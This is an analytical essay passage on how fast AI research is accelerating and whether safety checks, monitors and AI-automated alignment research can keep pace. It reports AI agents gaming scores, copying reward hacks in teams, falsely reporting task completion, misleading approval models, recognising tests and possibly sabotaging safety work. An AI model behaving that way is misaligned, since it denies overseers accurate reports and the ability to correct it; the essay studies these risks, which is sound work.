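
The February 2027 forecast deserves the least weight. To get it, the forecasters kept only the few simulations that matched METR's estimate. This is a sensible way to correct the model's settings, but if the model's structure is wrong, the simulations they kept will be wrong too. When they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later. They looked into why the model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusions.

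METR's estimate might also be too high. If the overall multiplier were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.2, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Mowshowitz reports Greenblatt had expected for the year. With the central estimate of 2 and Tadepalli's share of 44%, AI's contribution would be about 1.4. The case for moving SAR to 2027 therefore depends on a number so uncertain that it could be anywhere from unremarkable to alarming. Mowshowitz thought that people who were surprised hadn't been listening to what the companies were already telling them.

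The new forecasts are mostly about dates, but they also imply how soon TED-AI might follow the first SAR. If there is no SAR by the end of 2026, any TED-AI that arrives before 2028 must come less than a year after the first SAR. The forecasters therefore give at least a 35–65% chance that the step from SAR to TED-AI takes under a year. Getting from TED-AI to superintelligence would take more time.

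METR's earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, said that AI agents might match human researchers at challenging, months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends held. Expectations had changed by November 2026. The AI Futures Project then expected AI to replace a company's whole research staff the following year, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI's research capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

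The pilot study concerned a much larger acceleration than the one at Anthropic. Some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months, which implies a pace multiplier of perhaps 10 or more, far above a multiplier of 2.

### What a multiplier of two says about the interval

If METR is right, AI can already speed up a leading company's research substantially while people are still in charge. This is evidence against the most severe computing bottlenecks. In the CES formula with ρ = −1, even unlimited labour can only double the pace of software progress on fixed chips. But if AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and software used to supply half of that progress, then software is improving about 2.4 times as fast as before, which is already above the limit.

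But a less severe bottleneck would fit the same evidence. At ρ = −0.4, software progress could reach almost six times its old pace, and overall progress about 3.3 times. Research could therefore speed up much more and still level off soon after full automation. If Tadepalli is right about the extra chips, AI itself has sped up software progress only about 1.7-fold, which doesn't rule out even ρ = −1.

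We also can't tell from a multiplier of 2 whether the returns to research, r, are above 1, since it measures only the current pace. The pace has been rising, but part of the rise comes from AI taking over more tasks. In Kwa's formula, research doubles in speed when AI's share of the work goes from half to three quarters. Once AI does all the work, this source of acceleration ends, and progress can keep speeding up only if r is above 1 or the supply of chips grows faster.

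The multiplier could also rise above its present level. People still choose the experiments and review the results, and the agents often have to wait while they do. Removing that delay could suddenly speed up research at the start of the interval, even if no lasting acceleration follows.

Greenblatt estimates that six years of AI progress might take a company from AIs at the level of top experts to ones that would pass the AI Futures Project's test for superintelligence in AI research. Davidson and Houlden also use this estimate. At a steady multiplier of 2, that progress would take three years. At 3.3 it would take a little under two, and with a strong feedback loop it could take less than one. If ideas ran out faster than AI improved, the multiplier would fall and the interval would be longer than three years. METR's result is compatible with all of these outcomes, though an interval of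 decades would require progress to slow sharply after automation, or superintelligence to be much further away than Greenblatt thinks.

It might be further away, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. An AI could gain six years' worth of ability on those and still choose experiments badly, as the agents did in the two-paper experiment. Repeating METR's assessment every few months would help, especially if Anthropic let METR publish the computing power used for research separately from that used for training. If the pace kept rising after AI had taken over nearly all the work, and growth in chips had not sped up, that would be good evidence for a short interval.

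## How long safety checks take, and how far AI moves meanwhile

Unless a developer stops work, AI keeps improving while people check it. The amount of progress that goes by during a check is

length of the check × pace multiplier

At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, AI advances as much during a 90-day check as it would in 180 days at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, the same check spans 900 days of old-pace progress, or about two and a half years. These totals are higher if the pace rises during the check. For example, if it starts at twice the old pace and grows by the same percentage every day until it reaches four times the old pace on day 90, the check spans about 260 days of old-pace progress.

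A short interval also leaves time for fewer checks. At most six 60-day checks fit in a year if they run one after another. A company that trains ten generations of AI in that year must check some of them faster, check several at once or leave some unchecked.

The meaning of the formula's result depends on whether the developer uses the new model during the check. If the developer waits, the result is how much progress it gives up, and less careful competitors may not wait. If it uses the model immediately, the result is how far its newest systems may have advanced beyond that model by the time the check ends.

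### What sets the length of each check

Capability tests, which measure what a model can do, can be quick if suitable tasks already exist. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR gave the model a few tasks, such as doing open-ended research and writing it up, and speeding up NanoGPT's training under tight limits. But METR based most of its assessment on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It called the result preliminary.

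If the tasks are too easy, somebody has to build harder ones. In June, METR (2026) tried to quickly set an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR couldn't set a limit. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It wrote that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

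New tasks are slow to produce because experts usually have to do them first to show how hard they are. If a test needs 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 27 hours, and two people attempt each one, the attempts take 2,700 hours, or nearly seven weeks for ten experts working full time. Writing the tasks and making sure the scoring works take additional time.

In an alignment audit, auditors look for signs that a model deceives people, sabotages work or pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Audits take a long time when this behaviour is rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000 runs, auditors need about 300,000 runs. With enough chips the runs can happen at the same time, but each still takes its full length, so learning how a model behaves over an eleven-day project takes eleven days. Then somebody has to read the results. If software picks out the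 most suspicious 1% of those runs and a person spends ten minutes on each, the reading takes 500 hours, or twelve and a half weeks for one full-time auditor.

Some of the evidence can't be hurried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without the company knowing. This claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. That experience takes months to build up, and the more a new model differs from its predecessors, the weaker this evidence is.

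Outside review adds time to agree on access, get answers and let the developer check for confidential material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out on 28 October, more than five months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the two models it covers. The next review was much faster. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, 29 days after the date on the report. Anthropic sent a revised report partway through, so METR wrote two reviews.

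METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ran for four weeks from 16 February, but the report didn't appear until 19 May. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based on a single document, Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Even so, they published it 67 days after the public version of that report.

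A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Nobody can finish one until the tests and audits it relies on are done, and then someone with authority has to decide whether the argument is good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

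OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. If each review took 30 days, a model would spend 60 days under review before public release. But staff can use the model to help build its successor once it passes the first review, so only that review matters for the software feedback loop. The public may not know when that review has happened.

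Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model, so its speed depends on how long a problem can go unnoticed. Anthropic's report describes monitors that read records afterwards and others that can block an action before it happens. A monitor can also fail without anyone realising. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it affected protection against chemical and biological weapons.

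The table applies the formula to four of these checks.

| Check | Calendar time | Progress at a multiplier of 2 | Progress at a multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's access to Claude Mythos 5.1 | 14 days | 28 days | 4.6 months |
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 29 days | 58 days | 9.5 months |
| Jurkovic and colleagues' review of the August report | 67 days | 4.4 months | 1.8 years |
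| METR's assessment of four companies, start to publication | 92 days | 6 months | 2.5 years |

Safety checks take longer than the work itself because reviewers also wait for documents, answers and approvals. Hiring more reviewers would speed up the reading but wouldn't shorten these waits much.

### The models of 15 July

Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than before, as ai.rud.is observed, because the models had become too capable for the company's best task-based tests. METR's review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the 15 July cutoff. METR agreed that the risk from those models had been low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by the cutoff.

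If AI advances at twice the old pace, it makes about 226 days of old-pace progress in 113 days. At 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, the ends of METR's range, it makes 147 and 339 days of progress.

METR's access to Anthropic began 28 days after 15 July and lasted 78 days, and the review came out a week after the access ended. METR used those 78 days mainly for its larger study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A review of the threshold alone might have been quicker, but perhaps not by much, since Jurkovic and colleagues had only one document to study and still published just 16 days before this review. Scheduling, writing and clearance seem to take much of the time however deep the review goes.

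In the private version of its August report, Anthropic had already raised the possibility that its models had crossed the threshold, so the 113-day delay mattered more for people outside the company. Brinsa argues that once a model helps build its successor, oversight "either happens or doesn't" in the time between an advance inside a company and its disclosure. He considers the day most of Anthropic's staff get a new model one of the most useful dates in METR's study. From then on the model can help with research, even if the public has never heard of it.

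The delay probably did little harm in this case, since METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low. At a multiplier of 10, the same 113 days would include about three years of progress at the old pace, and Anthropic would have long since replaced the models METR was reviewing.

### Why tests wear out

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had reached that point by its February 2026 report, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Instead, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

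METR thought this evidence was inadequate. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Without other evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion in May because, in the months since the model's release, METR's own tests had shown that the model couldn't do research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The original tests couldn't have supplied this evidence. At a much higher pace multiplier, a company would have moved on to newer models before such evidence was available.

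METR was also running out of tasks long enough to test the strongest models. Of the 228 tasks in its earlier collection, only five took a skilled person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports. A single lucky success raises the score on those five by 20 percentage points. METR called its measurements in this range unstable and stopped giving precise figures for models above the 16-hour mark.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new set of much longer tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, meaning they completed tasks of that length half the time. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

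At that rate, if the longest tasks in a set are sixteen times the current horizon, models catch up after four doublings, so the set stays useful for a little over 14 months. If progress sped up from twice the old pace to ten times, and the horizon grew in proportion, the same set would stay useful for less than three months.

Timing people also takes longer as the tasks grow. An expert can finish a 27-hour task in less than a working week. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach about 630 hours in early 2028, and a full-time expert will need 3.6 months to do one task of that length. From then on, models' horizons would double before an expert could finish a single task that matched the horizon when they started. Several experts could split a long task, but then the test would partly measure how well they coordinate.

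METR could estimate the human times instead, as it already does for tasks that no human tester has completed, but that makes the results less precise. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how sensitive the results are to errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 either way if the time for every task were wrong in the same direction by as much as people usually differ from one another. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's analysis leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

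At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. A company that promised stricter precautions at a particular time horizon could therefore apply them four months late without knowing it, even if everyone agreed about the trend. ErnestScribbler also found a possible bias that the available data couldn't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

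Tests with no top score stay useful for longer. An agent can always try to train NanoGPT a little faster, and researchers can compare its result with the human record without timing anyone. But such tests cover only work that produces a number. METR has added open-ended tasks, which are harder to build and score. In one, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. In another, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So people still had to write the replacements for outdated tests themselves, at human speed.

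### Thirty-five seconds to stop, and longer to decide

Some problems develop too fast for human review. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes a simulated mathematics conference that Google DeepMind researchers ran with a hundred AI agents. A way of cheating spread and ruined the contest in about half an hour, before any person had read other agents' complaints.

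OpenAI has a system that could have stopped a problem like this in time. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every job in the company's research in which a model produces output, including agents running during training and testing. It stops a job's output within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself goes down.

Half an hour is about fifty times as long as 35 seconds. At the conference, the slow part was getting a complaint to a person who could act on it, and a faster way of stopping the agents wouldn't have shortened that delay. The 35 seconds also don't include the time someone needs to understand an alert and decide what to do.

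These delays matter more as agents get faster and more numerous. Greenblatt expects each agent to work 50 times as fast as a person at full automation. At that speed, an agent does about half an hour of human work in 35 seconds, and nearly 17 hours of it while someone takes 20 minutes to decide. Frontier reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. If that many agents worked at 50 times human speed, they would do about 250 years of one person's full-time work in those 20 minutes.

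A company can save time by automating the decision to stop a model. OpenAI automatically stops a training job if its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This works well for an event that is easy to recognise and should never happen, but automating a stop is harder when behaviour is only suspicious. If 30,000 agents each take one action a minute, they take 43 million a day. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 10,000 would raise over 4,000 false alarms a day. Stopping the work each time would be very expensive, and reviewing that many alarms carefully would take many people.

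After a stop, the developer still has to read transcripts, find out what went wrong, and decide whether it's safe to restart. This is an ordinary safety check and will usually take days or weeks. Control Room can keep a fast problem from getting worse during the investigation, but it doesn't speed up the investigation itself.

### A year's progress in a few weeks

In September 2026, a group of leading AI researchers and policy experts warned in a white paper that AI's growing ability to automate its own development could leave people very little time to respond. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that the group included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton. In one scenario, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. The group estimated that once AI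 can do research as well as an expert, a single developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

If a year of progress takes four weeks, the pace multiplier is 13. AI would then make what used to be half a year of progress during METR's ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and a year and a half of progress during a six-week check.

The paper calls an intelligence explosion far from certain. A shortage of computing power, difficulty in automating research, diminishing returns or long training runs could prevent it. Its authors have no special way of knowing how strong those obstacles are, and a warning from famous people isn't evidence about r. On Davidson and Houlden's estimates, a multiplier of 13 that lasted a whole year would be unlikely. But the scenario needs that pace for only a few weeks, which would be long enough for AI to advance beyond the model that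 outside reviewers were still studying.

The white paper calls for governments to be able to see how far companies have automated AI research, and to slow or pause it. It also suggests mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and safety requirements for testing powerful systems. Passing a law and hiring people who can enforce it often takes years. If the interval between the first AI that runs its own research and superintelligence might last only a year, governments need these powers before it starts. The white paper warns that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

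### What more time would fix

Some checks fail only because people don't have enough hours to do them. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. At an hour each, 20,000 incidents would take one person about ten years to review, but a hundred people only five weeks. Building harder tests and timing how long experts take on tasks are also slow and expensive, but people know how to do them.

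A developer can also do much of this work in advance. It can build tests well beyond its current models' abilities, agree on access with reviewers, and decide which results would stop it from using a model. When the model arrives, people only have to run the tests, read the results and apply the decision. That could bring an outside check closer to two weeks than to 113 days. At a high pace multiplier, though, the tests would quickly stop being useful, so the developer would need many in reserve.

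Other checks would fail however long they lasted, because outsiders lack access to some of the evidence. Someone could spend a year studying the public version of METR's assessment and still not see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. They expect better terms in future. Better access could improve the next review without lengthening it.

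Anthropic's staff survey had both kinds of problem. The company could have fixed the small sample by asking 160 people instead of 16. But people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's early-2025 experiment did, and if most of the staff make the same mistake, a bigger survey won't correct it.

Results from one model may also not hold for the next. Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations the possibility that abilities or tendencies change suddenly as models get bigger. A developer could study today's model for ten years and still miss a behaviour that appears only in its successor. It would have to test each successor too, with little time for each because many will appear in a short period.

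Extra time is least useful against a model that hides what it would do. The same report acknowledges that Anthropic's models might recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. If a model always knows when it is being tested and always behaves well then, running more tests won't expose it. A year-long audit would produce many reassuring transcripts, and the developer might trust them more than the results of a two-week audit. To catch the model, auditors would need tests that it can't tell apart from real work, or a way to detect deception from its internal calculations. Researchers are working on both, but neither is reliable yet.

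## Whether AI can do the checking

A short interval leaves too little time for safety checks if people have to do them. But the systems that speed up AI research could also test models, audit them and look for ways to make them safer. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, a capability loop that makes AI more capable and a safety loop in which AI that people can already use safely helps them make the next system safe to use. Oversight can keep working during a fast takeoff if the safety loop stays ahead of the capability loop or helps people slow it down.

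Suppose AI does 95% of the work in a six-week check almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The check then takes about two days. Even if AI is progressing ten times as fast as before, it advances in those two days about as much as it used to in three weeks, which is less than it used to advance during a six-week check. But if people still do half the work, the check takes three weeks, and AI advances in that time as much as it used to in about seven months.

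AI companies have planned for years to use AI for safety research. OpenAI's former superalignment team, quoted by Carlsmith, aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that automating this work becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, so that safety research can keep pace.

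For the plan to succeed, companies must devote a large share of their AI labour to safety, people must be able to verify the results, and the AIs doing the research must be trustworthy. Greenblatt estimates that a company at full automation would have the equivalent of a million workers, so even 5% would be 50,000. But competition gives companies a reason to put them on capability research instead. Outsiders can't easily see how companies divide this labour, and Anthropic dropped the part of METR's assessment that would have covered it. Carlsmith also worries that AI may become good at capability research long before it becomes good at safety research.

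Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a stage at which AI can improve safety radically but can't yet disempower humanity. If this stage would last a year at the old pace of progress, it would last about five weeks at ten times that pace. The stage may also not exist. He says MIRI's leaders think that AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for improving safety until alignment research has advanced radically, and that people would need to enhance their own intelligence to make those advances.

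### Agents that did alignment research

People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small-scale version of this problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with a weak model in place of the people and a stronger one in place of the smarter AI. The strong model learns from the weak model's judgements. It scores 0 if it does no better than the weak model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if it had learned from the correct answers.

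Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. The copies worked for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

The agents' methods worked better in mathematics than in code. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), their best method scored 0.94 when applied to mathematics and 0.47 when applied to code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its real training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic cautions that this was an early trial of a single idea.

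The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which were right. Others ran the code they were supposed to be judging, so they didn't need the weak teacher. The team disqualified the entries it caught.

A second experiment was closer to what a company would need. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix in small models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They could train a model for about half an hour per attempt, and they never saw the test questions. For all ten problems, the model trained with the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents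 didn't know about.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven problems the researchers covered, the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150, so a company could afford many more attempts by agents.

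The most relevant result came from using a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions, and the best one raised the early version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65%. The released version, which went through all of Anthropic's own alignment training, scored 72%.

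Getting that close in under three days is impressive, and it suggests that AI could soon take over a good part of this work. But Chen and colleagues judged Sonnet 5 on the same audit whose score it was trying to improve, and the audit covered only the ten known problems. They also didn't test whether such gains last through a long period of further training on other tasks.

### Proof, experiment and judgement

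Alignment researchers lack a good measure for some of what they need to know. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith distinguishes work that people can test by experiment or formal methods from "conceptual" work, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it.

| Safety question | What would answer it | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Can the software that confines a model ever open a network connection? | Computer-checked proof | The theorem leaves out a route that matters |
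| Does a training method make a model less deceptive on a benchmark? | Experiment | The improvement doesn't carry over to real use |
| Is the evidence good enough to let the model help build its successor? | Judgement | The reviewers all make the same mistake |

Automation is safest with questions like the one about network connections. A proof checker such as Lean gives the same result no matter who wrote the proof, so a developer could use proofs from a fast AI it didn't trust. Carlsmith suggests that if AI can prove enough code secure, a rogue AI could find it much harder to copy itself out of a company or break into other computers. People would still have to make sure that the theorem matches what they meant to prove, and nobody knows how to write "this model won't deceive its developers" as a theorem.

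Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about the rest. The first goal is an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human researchers, and people already have some practice judging work at that level. He thinks experiments can probably get developers most of the way to that goal. They could then use automated researchers to run huge numbers of further experiments on how to evaluate conceptual work, for example by splitting a hard question into easier ones or by studying what happens inside a model as it answers. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve many of these problems, because they want to automate other sciences.

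In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute say they think automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if the AIs have no hidden agenda. They point out that a capability researcher can train a model and measure what it can do, but an alignment researcher can't let a dangerous model loose to see whether it misbehaves, and has to rely on indirect evidence. Even ordinary experiments involve judgement about which behaviour to look for and what a transcript means.

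Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than those of human researchers. Training an AI on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it was being tested for scheming.

Carlsmith's case is the stronger one wherever developers have a good measurement, as the experiments with Claude show. But the trial on Sonnet 4 shows that a method can score almost perfectly on small models and do little for a large one. Deciding whether to trust a new model depends on many such extrapolations.

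### Shared mistakes and inherited ones

More tests don't help much if they all have the same flaw. Suppose an honest model always passes a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and a scheming model passes half the time. If a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, ten passes on independent tests reduce that probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every scheming model pass. After ten passes the probability of scheming is about 9%, and a million more passes on tests of the same kind would still leave it at about 9%.

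Bowkis and colleagues think AI will make this problem worse, because copies of one model share blind spots and can produce so much research that people can't trace what depends on what. Wen and colleagues saw a mild version of this when the nine agents, if not given different starting points, quickly settled on similar ideas. Using checkers from several developers would help, but probably less than their number suggests, because companies train their models in similar ways.

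Mistakes can also pass from one generation to the next. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps establish that the next one is safe. If each judgement has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%.

A later generation might notice an earlier mistake, which is how science usually corrects itself. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light waves, until experiments helped change their minds. Their mistake did no harm in the meantime, but if a developer wrongly clears a scheming model, that model may be doing the next round of checks.

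Such a model might do capability research well but deliberately do safety research badly, which Carlsmith calls "differential sabotage". This could look like a lack of skill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, but poor performance alone doesn't reveal the cause.

Current models are already somewhat unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. In the experiment with ten alignment problems, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of the 39 cases, agents reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight they tried to mislead the AI that approved their plans. The rate is low, but these agents weren't trying very hard to hide their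 cheating, and the monitor could have missed others that tried harder.

### Checkers that work in teams

Companies will probably use teams of agents for large safety projects, and an agent that behaves well alone may not do so in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report a task they couldn't complete.

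When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could see its teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the 94% isn't a general rate for AI. GPT-4.1 reacted similarly, with cheating rising from 9% to 86% after one accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites a study in which an older Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task.

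Catching the cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. Vaid had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. A developer who looked only at the reviewer's accuracy would have missed this.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted. Replacing the agents also helped. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 39% of fresh agents working only from their predecessors' notes and 32% of agents who had started with an empty record.

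Vaid's setup strongly encouraged cheating, because cheating was the only way to pass every test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Real safety work may encourage cheating less, but it also has fewer clear rules, so cheating could be harder to recognise.

Teams of AI agents can fail even when no agent cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

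The teams' programs missed more patients than the single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. But on the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's gap between teams and a single agent was only 3 points, the smallest of the five. How well a model works in teams on one task is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do so on another.

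Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume somebody else will act. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was harming patients, and to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, those three differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but much less of the gap in the news task.

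The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work. Together, these steps brought the teams' behaviour close to a single agent's in most cases. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. A company that relied on AIs routinely reviewing one another could therefore get much less safety than it expected, although appointing a safety lead is easy. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their remedies can at best make a team as safe as they assume a single agent is.

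### Hoping that AI finds the answer

According to Patel's summary of their November 2026 interview, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the intended task) and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

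Several approaches together could do better than any one of them. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be 78%. If they always failed together, for the same reason, the chance would still be 40%. Developers would also need to know which method had worked before they relied on it.

Two months earlier, Christiano had written in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry wasn't on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He blamed the recent speed of progress and the continued difficulty of alignment. So he hopes AI will help, but he isn't predicting that its help will be enough.

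The hope also looks circular, since people would need trustworthy AI to find out how to make AI trustworthy. Carlsmith answers that the early systems need only be about as good as top human researchers, and that people can check much of what they produce. This answer is reasonable for a method that people can test on a model before relying on it, but much weaker for a theory about how a far more capable mind will behave, especially if developers have only a few weeks to decide whether to believe it.

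### A test of whether checking keeps pace

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure how well AI handles questions of judgement. Researchers could give it the records of a finished project that is too recent to be in its training data, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could also have one team use AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses AI to try to find them.

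Researchers can test how well an AI checks work by hiding errors in it, because they know what the AI should find. If a checker found all of 59 randomly chosen errors, researchers could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. But each generation of AI would also have to find the flaws that researchers had planted in a more capable successor, and the success rate would have to stay as high over several generations.

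The checks would also have to get faster as the pace multiplier rose, which may be impossible for some problems. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training, but they expect harder failures to appear only when a model works for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability even if AI did all the research. Chen and colleagues suggest training AI to predict which methods will work, so that developers can run long experiments only on the most promising ones.

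Flaws that nobody has thought of planting are the hardest to check for. Chen and colleagues propose training an AI to forecast them from what developers know about earlier models. Developers could test this on past releases by withholding everything they learned after a certain model and asking the AI to predict what would go wrong with the next one. Regularly predicting failures that surprised people at the time would be much better evidence of the AI's forecasting ability than another high score on a list of known problems.

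## Whether deliberate delay can make room for checks

A company can give its safety checks more time by slowing its own research, and a government can order every company to do so. By December 2026, the head of a leading developer, more than a thousand AI company employees and several outside groups had called for some form of deliberate delay. The proposed delays range from two weeks per model to many years in total.

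### Amodei's two essays

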